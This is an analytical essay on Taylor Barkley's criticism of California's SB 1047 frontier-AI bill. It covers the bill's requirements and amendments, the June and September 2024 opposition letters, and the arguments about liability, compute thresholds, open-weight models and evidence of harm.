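# Taylor Barkley's criticism of California's SB 1047

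## SB 1047 and Barkley's record on it

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts the bill with state laws on the outputs of AI systems, such as Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop the models.

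Taylor Barkley, director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, opposed SB 1047. He signed two letters against it in 2024, and in 2025 he co-wrote an article asking Congress to override state AI laws. The bill changed substantially between the first letter and the veto, so an objection to the June text may not apply to the final one.

### What the bill required

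The duties in the final version applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models whose training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and developers measure the computing used in training by counting these steps. In its June analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the FLOP threshold, so the duties were meant for models that companies had yet to build. From 2027, a state agency could change the FLOP threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

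What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", and the definition set a high bar:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
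- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and have the means to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. That limit matters for open-weight models (called "open-source" in the letters Barkley signed), because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

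Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The remaining provisions of the final text, which is held in the AI legislation archive AGORA (2024), dealt with checking and enforcement. The bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees and contractors from taking concerns to the state or punish them for doing so, even if the concerns were about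 models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to establish who their customers were and whether those customers meant to train a covered model.

The bill made the attorney general responsible for enforcement, with the power to sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. Penalties could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

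The bill also set up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to computing for research. This part imposed no requirements on developers and would take effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

### The June text and the final text

The first letter Barkley signed was a response to the bill as it stood in early June, so the middle column below is based on the Legislature's text of 5 June 2024. The right-hand column is based on the bill that went to Newsom.

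| | Text of 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology that would review developers' certifications, issue guidance and charge fees | No such division. Developers report to the attorney general; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves rules and guidance from the Government Operations Agency |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model will lack hazardous capabilities or that safeguards will contain them | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
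| Perjury | Yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed yearly statement, with no perjury clause |
| Civil penalties before harm occurs | Available for any violation from 2026 on | Only where a violation causes death, injury, theft or damage to property, or poses an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuning threshold | More than 25 percent of the computing that went into the original model | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million |

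Reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, means doing what a sensible developer would do to prevent harm. It was hardly a new burden in itself. In its analysis for an April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's existing Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. "Reasonable assurance" had a less settled meaning, though the June text specified that it meant neither full nor practical certainty.

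The row on penalties needs a qualification. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty without any harm, but could get an injunction, or an order to delete a model, only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for penalties but no longer for injunctions. The amendments therefore narrowed the state's power to act before a disaster, but a developer that published no safety protocol could still have faced a court order.

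Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data. The original developer kept its duties towards the modified model unless the fine-tuning reached the threshold, in which case responsibility passed to whoever had done it. The June version set the threshold at a quarter of the compute used to train the original model. For an original model of exactly 10^26 FLOP, that is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the final figure, but the gap widens for larger models. For an original model of 10^27 FLOP, the June rule would have held the first developer responsible until someone else had used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on changes, about eight times the final figure.

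Even the lower figure worried the Privacy Committee's analysts, who otherwise favoured the bill. They noted that OpenAI reports changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. A developer would have to vouch for its model across an enormous range of possible alterations, and the analysts wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Their remedy was to let the state revise the threshold as evidence came in, but the problem would remain until then.

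Some amendments made the bill stricter. The June text left outside audits largely to the developer's judgement, but the final text required them. The Privacy Committee also removed the limited duty exemption, so the full set of duties applied to every covered model. The exemption had spared developers most duties if they could show that their model lacked hazardous capabilities. Wiener accepted its removal at the committee's hearing on 18 June, according to the CalMatters transcript.

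### From introduction to veto

The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024) has the full record of votes. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May.

The bill met resistance only once it reached the Assembly. The Privacy Committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June, the Judiciary Committee 9 to 1 on 2 July, and the Appropriations Committee 11 to 3 on 15 August. Amendments on 19 and 22 August added most of the concessions in the table, including the reasonable care standard and the removal of the perjury clause. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine, even though it had, on balance, become easier on developers. The most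 likely explanation is that its opponents had organised in the meantime.

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed it, and the AI company Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the bill's supporters, treats this split as refuting the charge that big AI companies had designed the bill to hurt their competitors.

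The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered (MPR News, 2024). The legislature did not override the veto, and Wiener introduced a different frontier-model bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### Barkley's career and his statements on the bill

Barkley comes from southern California and works in Washington, where he has spent his career in free-market technology policy. *Taylor Barkley*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, lists his posts. He was assistant director of outreach for technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and government affairs manager at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. He then directed technology and innovation work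 at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded, and afterwards at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. The center says he managed its research agenda and strategy for technology. He next joined the Abundance Institute. The Beacon Center, a Tennessee think tank, also lists him as a senior fellow.

His degree is in history and political science, and all these posts were in policy, outreach or government affairs. He is a specialist in regulation with long experience of state legislation, and an informed outsider on the technical questions SB 1047 raises.

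Three statements make up his known record on the bill and the question it raised:

- In June 2024 he was one of ten signatories of a letter to Wiener and the legislature. The others were Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy; Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics; Lisa Nelson of ALEC Action; Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute; Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute; Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute; Nathan Leamer of the Digital First Project; and Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the White House budget office. They objected to the exemption and the liability attached to it, the cost of compliance, the size threshold and the effect on open-weight models.
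- In September 2024 he signed the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto. He is number 88 of the 228 people on its list, most of them founders, engineers, investors and academics. The page bears the date 16 September 2023, evidently a slip for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023.
- In July 2025 he and Edward Longe, of the James Madison Institute in Florida, published an article in *The Washington Times*. Barkley and Longe argue there for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides or bars state law on the same subject.

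The June signatories had asked the legislature to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The legislature then made substantial changes, but at least five of the ten signatories (Chilson, Castro, Melugin, Leamer and Barkley) still signed the letter requesting a veto. Evidently, they thought the amendments did not go far enough or did not address their main objections. The veto letter is too short to show which, with only a few sentences against the bill, chiefly about open-source development, investment and small business.

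Chilson added his own message to the veto letter, warning that a reasonable-care standard would push every developer towards the same safety practices. Barkley's entry in the list of signatories gives only his name and job title. No article, testimony or speech on SB 1047 under his name alone has come to light, and the June letter does not identify who drafted it. The joint letters show which arguments he was willing to endorse, but not which he would have emphasized most or whether any originated with him.

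## Liability, compliance costs and the size threshold in the June 2024 letter

The coalition submitted its letter for the legislative record on 14 June 2024, according to ALEC Action (2024), the free-market advocacy group whose chief executive signed it. The legislature had amended SB 1047 on 5 June, and the Assembly's Privacy Committee rewrote it on 18 June. The letter opens by objecting to the limited duty exemption, which the committee's rewrite removed, so this objection needs to be tested against the 5 June text as well as the final one.

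### The limited duty exemption

In the copy of the letter hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics, the signatories argue that the exemption would write into law the precautionary principle, which holds that nobody should go ahead with a risky activity until they can show it is safe. They wrote that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began, and could expose developers to criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control.

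In fact the exemption was a way out of the bill's duties, and developers were free to ignore it. Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a developer "may determine" that its model qualifies. The procedure had five steps:

1. Before training, the developer could compare its planned model with existing ones. The planned model qualified if it would be no more capable than a model below the size threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had an exemption.
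2. To claim the exemption at this stage, the developer had to take account of the applicable safety guidance and send the Frontier Model Division its reasons, under penalty of perjury.
3. A developer that made no claim could still train the model. It first had to meet the bill's security, shutdown and protocol requirements. It could not begin while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
4. After training, the developer had to test the model. If it could give reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, even after later modification, the exemption applied and most duties lapsed.
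5. Otherwise the developer had to add safeguards before release, certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents.

The text was fairly lenient about mistakes. A developer that mistakenly claimed an early exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the other duties. An exemption counted as unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, such as one a rival with a comparable model had already identified.

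*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of the bill, analyses a slightly earlier version. Its author expected that perhaps three frontier organisations would have to argue for an exemption from scratch, while everyone else would point to a stronger model that already had one. The author also expected exemptions to be common, because the first models above the threshold would probably not be dangerous.

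The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to decide a model was safe before training it, but could not test the model without training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, quotes this complaint with approval. But the complaint, like the coalition's letter, does not account for the bill's third step, which let a developer train without an exemption as long as it took precautions.

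The coalition had a valid concern but attributed it to the wrong provision. The protocol in the third step had to give reasonable assurance, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability or that safeguards would contain it. Every developer of a covered model therefore had to make some judgement about the model before training it.

"Guarantee" overstates how firm that judgement had to be. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" safety among the main distortions of the debate. Brookings agreed with critics that nobody could meet such a standard, but noted that the bill itself disclaimed certainty. The bill's earlier wording was stricter. Until 5 June, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities,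 according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The signatories cannot have relied only on that version, because their letter cites the $100 million test that the 5 June amendment introduced.

The Privacy Committee removed the exemption partly because of the catch-22 complaint and partly because its analysts saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all very large models as risky. An update to *Thoughts on SB 1047* calls the change regrettable, arguing that it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

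### Perjury and civil liability

Under the June text, developers could be held criminally liable only for perjury, not for someone else's misuse of a model. They had to swear to any early exemption claim, their test results after training and their yearly certificate of compliance.

Two weeks later, Wiener answered the same charge from the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, though he did not answer the coalition directly. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that harm from a model or a wrong prediction about its performance would not be perjury either. Brookings cited California's test for perjury, which requires that a defendant willfully declare something true while knowing it to be false, and added that prosecutors rarely bring such charges.

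The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August. Its *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) concedes that Wiener was broadly right about intent, but argues that executives would have to swear to guesses, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause. They might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote danger, and their lawyers would then tell them to list every risk imaginable, which would make the certificates less informative. The fear of prosecution looks exaggerated, because an honest omission is not a knowing falsehood, but it is more plausible that executives would list too many risks. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

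The coalition had a stronger case on civil liability. The June text allowed penalties before any harm occurred and let courts award damages to people harmed by a violation. Liability depended on the developer's own precautions, but those precautions had to stop other people from using the model, or a modified copy, to cause a critical harm. A court might therefore judge the precautions in light of what someone else had done.

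Wiener made his bill sound more limited than it was when he told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. In July, the bill did not yet restrict civil penalties to such cases. His better argument was that existing tort law already lets anyone injured by a model of any size sue its developer. Andreessen Horowitz replied that developers' contracts with users usually govern such disputes, and that courts then bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. But that rule would do little to protect developers in the cases the bill was written for, because the losses would include deaths and wrecked infrastructure, and most of the victims would have signed no contract.

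### Reasonable care and Chilson's "monoculture"

By the end of August, the part of the objection about criminal liability was out of date. According to Brookings, the state's ordinary civil liability for false statements to government had replaced the perjury clause. Brookings also said the "reasonable care" standard was probably less demanding than the "reasonable assurance" standard it replaced.

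The California Legislature's final text also partly addressed the complaint about actions beyond a developer's control. It excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. It also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to them. The June text had barred a developer from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while the final text barred it only from using or releasing one.

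The rest of the objection still applied. A developer had to write its protocol before training, and the protocol had to address changes other people might make to the model. After a disaster, a court would decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

Barkley's colleague Neil Chilson drew a separate argument from this uncertainty in the message he attached to the *Open Letter*. Under a reasonable-care standard, he wrote, companies must guess what a court will later accept, and the safest guess is "to do exactly what everyone else is doing". A developer that tried a new approach to safety would risk heavy liability if the approach failed. Chilson argued that safety practices would therefore stop changing, and that the resulting "monoculture" would make AI less safe.

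The June text partly supported this. It required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took account of whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers. A company that expects that comparison has a reason to keep its protocol similar to theirs. The final bill required developers to publish their protocols, which would have made copying easier.

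But Chilson's argument applies mainly to a developer that wants to replace a common practice with something new. A developer that keeps the usual tests and adds another takes on little extra risk and might look more careful in court. Judges also treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, so a developer that follows it can still lose if the whole industry is careless. And negligence law already applies to AI developers, so some of the pressure to conform exists without SB 1047. Chilson identified a real incentive, but he gave no example of liability stopping safety practice from changing in another industry, and he did not show in his message how much the bill would have added to the existing pressure.

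### Fees, guidance and startups

The letter's signatories objected that following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees to support the Frontier Model Division "would be expensive and time-consuming for many AI companies". They expected this to drive some businesses out of the state and discourage new startups, but gave no figures.

The complaint about guidance was a good one. The June text required developers without an exemption to implement "all" covered guidance. This meant guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and industry best practices, including any precautions adopted by developers of comparable models. Read literally, the bill required them to copy every rival's precautions, even those that conflicted or that the rival had kept private. SIIA (2024), a software trade association,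 had objected in May that nobody could yet say what best practice was, and asked the state to wait for NIST to finish its work.

Wiener defended the general approach in August, when Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, raised a similar concern. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed to a detailed draft that NIST had just issued and argued that a law tied to outside standards can keep up with a changing field. By then the Privacy Committee had removed the definition of covered guidance. The final text required developers to review their protocols every year in light of industry best practices, a much lighter demand.

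The Division could charge fees no higher than the reasonable cost of its own work, but the bill gave no figure for that cost. As a rough guide, *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), an official estimate for a later proposal, puts the running costs of a fee-funded California commission to oversee frontier AI companies in the tens of millions of dollars a year. If the Division had cost $20 million a year and five developers had shared the bill equally, each would have paid $4 million, or 4 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run covered by the bill. The legislature's summary of the final bill does not mention fees. Developers would instead have had to pay for a yearly outside audit, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that auditors had no agreed measures of AI safety.

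The weakest part of the cost objection is the claim that "many" companies would pay. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements "are not onerous", because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and largely matched what the developers of such models already claimed to do. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Yoshua Bengio (2024) also called the requirements light, compared them to commitments that companies had already made to the White House, and argued that the $100 million threshold would spare startups. Wiener's office helped to place the article. Neither Bengio nor the committee's analysts estimated the cost of compliance, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can presumably afford to write and follow a safety protocol.

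Andreessen Horowitz disputed that startups were safe, saying that many AI startups, including several in its portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to cover training. But the bill counted the cost of computing for a single model, and a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law, which Brookings called a misreading of the term "developer". The firm was right that in early August the threshold for fine-tuning was still a quantity of computing with no minimum cost. Amendments later that month added the $10 million floor.

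The closest thing to a cost estimate came from the bill's opponents. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) reports a consultancy's finding that large parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. The study itself, Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), gives 2023 figures for one such industry: 3,496 establishments, 111,259 jobs, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. California would lose those amounts if the entire industry disappeared. But the industry's official category covers research and development across engineering and the physical and life sciences, and hardly any of those establishments could have trained a covered model. Estimating the effect of SB 1047 would require knowing what compliance would cost a covered developer and how developers would respond, and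 nobody on either side seems to have published such an estimate.

Legislators later took company size into account. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments to Wiener's next frontier-model bill, SB 53, gave lighter reporting duties to developers making less than $500 million. The amendments also protected false statements that a developer had made reasonably and in good faith, which was close to what critics of the perjury clause had wanted.

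### The $100 million line

The signatories criticized the definition of a covered model. They wrote that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that the Division would have a reason to go through companies' finances to check it. They also objected that a company that crossed the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later might not be regulated at all, because computing would have become cheaper.

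The bill partly addressed cost by using market prices for cloud computing, which made a developer's actual spending irrelevant. If a chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 71 million chip-hours and is valued at $143 million, even if the developer owns its chips. Salaries and building costs did not count. The bill did not specify whether abandoned runs or the computing used to generate training data counted, and a developer close to the threshold could have argued either way.

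The fear of intrusive investigations has less support. The June text let the Division review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but gave it no power to demand a developer's financial records. The Division could ask operators of large computing clusters for records of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, which would have given it some way to find undeclared models.

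The arithmetic behind the complaint about timing is correct. Suppose a company's training run costs $110 million and computing prices fall by 30 percent a year. Six months later, the same run would cost $110 million × 0.7^0.5, or about $92 million, and fall outside the law. A competitor would need to wait only a little over three months to avoid coverage. The first company would remain covered even after prices dropped, because the bill used prices at the time of training (in the final version, at the start of training).

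At that rate of decline, a six-month delay would bring a training run below the $100 million threshold only if it would otherwise cost between $100 million and about $120 million. The cost of a $500 million run would take four and a half years to fall below the threshold.

"In perpetuity" is also too strong. The bill applied to particular models, not permanently to companies, and a developer that withdrew a model would have few duties left beyond keeping records for five years. Under the June text, a developer could also use testing to qualify for the limited duty exemption, which the signatories attacked. Their point about lasting coverage became stronger once the committee removed that exemption. The final text instead allowed a state agency to raise the FLOP threshold starting in 2027, which on a plain reading would release older models below the new level.

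Supporters could reply that a threshold should follow the frontier. Andreessen Horowitz quoted an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, or about twofold every six months. At that rate, a competitor that repeats a $110 million run six months late uses about half as much computing as the new leaders. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, the cost of a frontier run still grows nearly threefold, so the leading companies stay well above $100 million while those behind them fall below it. Brookings said the dollar test was meant to let smaller companies train large models without being covered as computing became cheaper. The export controls of the 1990s, which Andreessen Horowitz gave as an example of a bad threshold because they would have treated a modern smartphone as a supercomputer, had no such adjustment.

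The investors also warned that the bill's coverage would spread quickly. They cited Epoch AI data from mid-2024 showing that at least three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. These three were trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached it. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, it would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, so the leading developers had very probably crossed the higher threshold by late 2026.

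However, a model does not become less dangerous because it is cheaper to train. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be capable of mass harm, the dollar test would exempt more of their developers from the bill each year, just as such models became easier to build. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw that the legislature might then have to lower the dollar figure. The dollar test causes the unequal treatment that the coalition described, and the simplest fix would be to drop it and regulate by computing power alone, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* recommends. Both companies in the example would then be regulated, which the signatories were unlikely to want.

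## Open models, evidence of harm and the September 2024 veto

The September letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, makes its case against the bill in a single sentence, which states that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses but does not explain how. The June letter comes closer to an explanation in its fourth objection, that precaution combined with liability would amount to a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

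The argument is that a developer cannot take back a model's parameters, or weights, after publishing them. Other people can then modify the model, and the developer may be liable for what they do with it. To avoid that risk, the developer stops publishing its best models, and the startups and safety researchers who relied on them have to do without.

The June signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model. They could have added that models "near today's frontier" were exempt, because they had used only about a tenth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The objection is stronger as a prediction about later models, though even there the $100 million test would have softened the effect. If computing prices fall by 30 percent a year, the cost of a $200 million training run drops below $100 million in about two years. Anyone could then train and publish an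 equivalent model without any duties under the bill. Open models might have fallen further behind the frontier, but they would not have disappeared.

### Shutting down a released model

A developer cannot shut down a model that other people are running on their own machines, so requiring developers to be able to do so would have ruled out open release. Kohler reports that Fei-Fei Li made this objection and added that other developers would not build on a model that might be shut down.

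Wiener told his critics on 1 July that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The wording was less clear than that because, according to Brookings, the June amendment limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but did not put the same limit on "a covered model". The August amendments added that limit, as the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), shows.

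This provision therefore would not have affected a startup running downloaded weights on its own computers, but one that used a model through the developer's servers could have lost access in a shutdown. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing to train a covered model. By September, when Barkley signed the second letter, the shutdown objection no longer applied to open models.

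### Responsibility for modified copies

The bill's defenders had a second reply, about fine-tuning. *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to House Democrats who opposed the bill, explains that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. Wiener made a similar point in *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), by the news service MLex, saying that developers would not be responsible if someone turned their open model into what was effectively a different one.

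But besides costing $10 million, the fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $43 million at $2 an hour for an H100 chip. If someone had spent $20 million on changes, the original developer would still have been responsible because the fine-tuning fell short of the compute threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* correctly states both conditions.

The modifications that worried people were much cheaper. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill required the original developer's protocol and safeguards to cover modified copies, which it called "derivatives", as well as the original model. It barred release if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. The developer also had to take reasonable care to make harmful actions by derivatives traceable, as far as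 was reasonably possible.

The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, but none of these had that limit. Kevin Werbach wrote in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a post in his newsletter Accountable AI, that Meta would be responsible for its own version of a future Llama model "but not for versions run by others". He was right only about shutdowns, because the rest of the bill would have required Meta to consider what others might do with the model before publishing it.

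The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the $2.50 fine-tuning. Mowshowitz took the original developer to be responsible for cheap fine-tuning, which was probably the intention. A court could have reached the same result on other grounds, since a developer that publishes a dangerous model whose safeguards can be removed in under an hour has arguably "materially enabled" the harm. Still, a company deciding whether to publish would not have known how a court would read the definition.

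Brookings reached a narrower conclusion than either letter. The bill made open release harder to the extent that a jury might find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care. But the bill would have changed little if existing negligence law already led to the same verdict, and in 2024 it was unclear whether it did.

### Would developers have stopped publishing?

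Several people outside the coalition expected the bill to affect open models. The law firm Gibson Dunn predicted this in *Regulating the Future* (2024), and MLex reported concerns at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that companies might delay open releases or not train open models at all. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote in a message added to the veto letter that open developers depend on models from large organisations and that the bill would make publishing those models "far too risky".

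These are predictions about what other companies would do. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the worst case, in which Meta and similar companies close their models and startups that cannot afford to train their own are left without one. The article attributes that fear to the bill's opponents, not to Meta. Meta opposed the bill, but its opposition does not show that it would have closed its models if the bill had become law.

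A company worried about liability could also have tested its model before releasing it. The bill allowed publication if the tests showed that the model, even with its safeguards removed, added little to what people could already do. The letters' best argument concerns models that are probably safe but whose developers cannot be confident about every modification, because the bill could plausibly have discouraged their release. The bill was meant to prevent the open release of models that would help someone cause mass casualties.

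Startups stood to lose less than the veto letter implies, because they would have kept every model already published and any new one below the threshold. Two signatories, Cole Roberts of the healthcare AI company Tulip Trials and Nick Schifano of FastCatalog.ai, said their companies used open models. Roberts said Tulip Trials could not do its work without them, and Schifano said FastCatalog.ai used them for reasoning tasks. Neither explained why their company would need a model that cost over $100 million to train, though better open models would presumably have helped both.

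Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had already begun moving its offices out of California. This is the most concrete reaction in the published messages. But moving would not have helped a company that the bill covered because, as Wiener had pointed out in July, the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were.

The June letter's point about safety research is stronger. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, which they cannot get through a chatbot or a paid service. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, made the same point in his message to Newsom. Even Werbach, who supported the bill, thought open models spread power more widely and improved safety by bringing in more developers, but Yoshua Bengio stressed that releasing them could do irreversible harm. The two views are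 compatible, and they explain why the bill's supporters disagreed about whether having fewer open frontier models would be a loss.

### Barkley on hypothetical harms

In his veto letter, Newsom also wrote that regulation should be "grounded in evidence" and make AI safer in concrete ways, but he did not specify what evidence would be enough. Barkley said more about this on Federalist Radio Hour, a podcast from the conservative magazine *The Federalist*, shortly after 17 September, when Newsom signed three bills on AI-generated election content.

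Speaking about deepfakes in an interview, Barkley first said that nobody should ever make policy from hypotheticals, then corrected this to say that policy should never rest "purely" on them. He said lawmakers should ask what harm has occurred and how best to prevent it, and that a new law is only one possible answer. The interview shows how he thinks about evidence, but neither he nor the host mentions SB 1047 in the 41 minutes that the transcript covers.

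Barkley cited data on deepfakes from the Abundance Institute, which had been tracking news coverage. It had counted about 35,000 media mentions of AI and the US election, but only four cases of political campaigns using AI-generated content. He added that a fake call imitating President Biden had not kept New Hampshire voters at home, and that journalists, fact-checkers and social media users were quick to expose fakes.

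This kind of evidence is much less useful for catastrophes than for deepfakes, which are common enough to count and which people can correct afterwards. A disaster on the scale SB 1047 was written for would be rare and irreversible. Suppose the chance of one were 10 percent a year. The chance of two years without a disaster would still be 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so two such years after ChatGPT's release would be weak evidence about whether the risk was 10 percent or close to zero, and even weaker evidence about the risk from more capable future models.

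Barkley also complained in the interview that legislators define AI so broadly that their rules cover spreadsheets and photo editing. SB 1047's definition was broad too, but its main duties applied only above the computing and cost thresholds, so on this point the bill came closer to what he was asking for than the election laws did.

### The case for acting before a catastrophe

Lofgren, the California congresswoman, said SB 1047 concentrated on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those harms.

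The supporters relied on forecasts and expert opinion. Anthropic said its work with biological and cyber specialists pointed to serious misuse "in as little as 1-3 years". *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from the senator's office, cites a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting hold of AI. In it, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that catastrophic threats might develop quickly. This is the kind of evidence available before a harm has happened, and a legislature that refuses to act on it has to accept that better information will come only after the first disaster.

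The bill's rules on testing, record-keeping and incident reports would have produced better information without waiting for a disaster. An opponent could reply that a reporting law would have done this without the threat of liability. That is a fair objection to the bill's design, but anyone who makes it concedes that the state should act before it has proof of harm.

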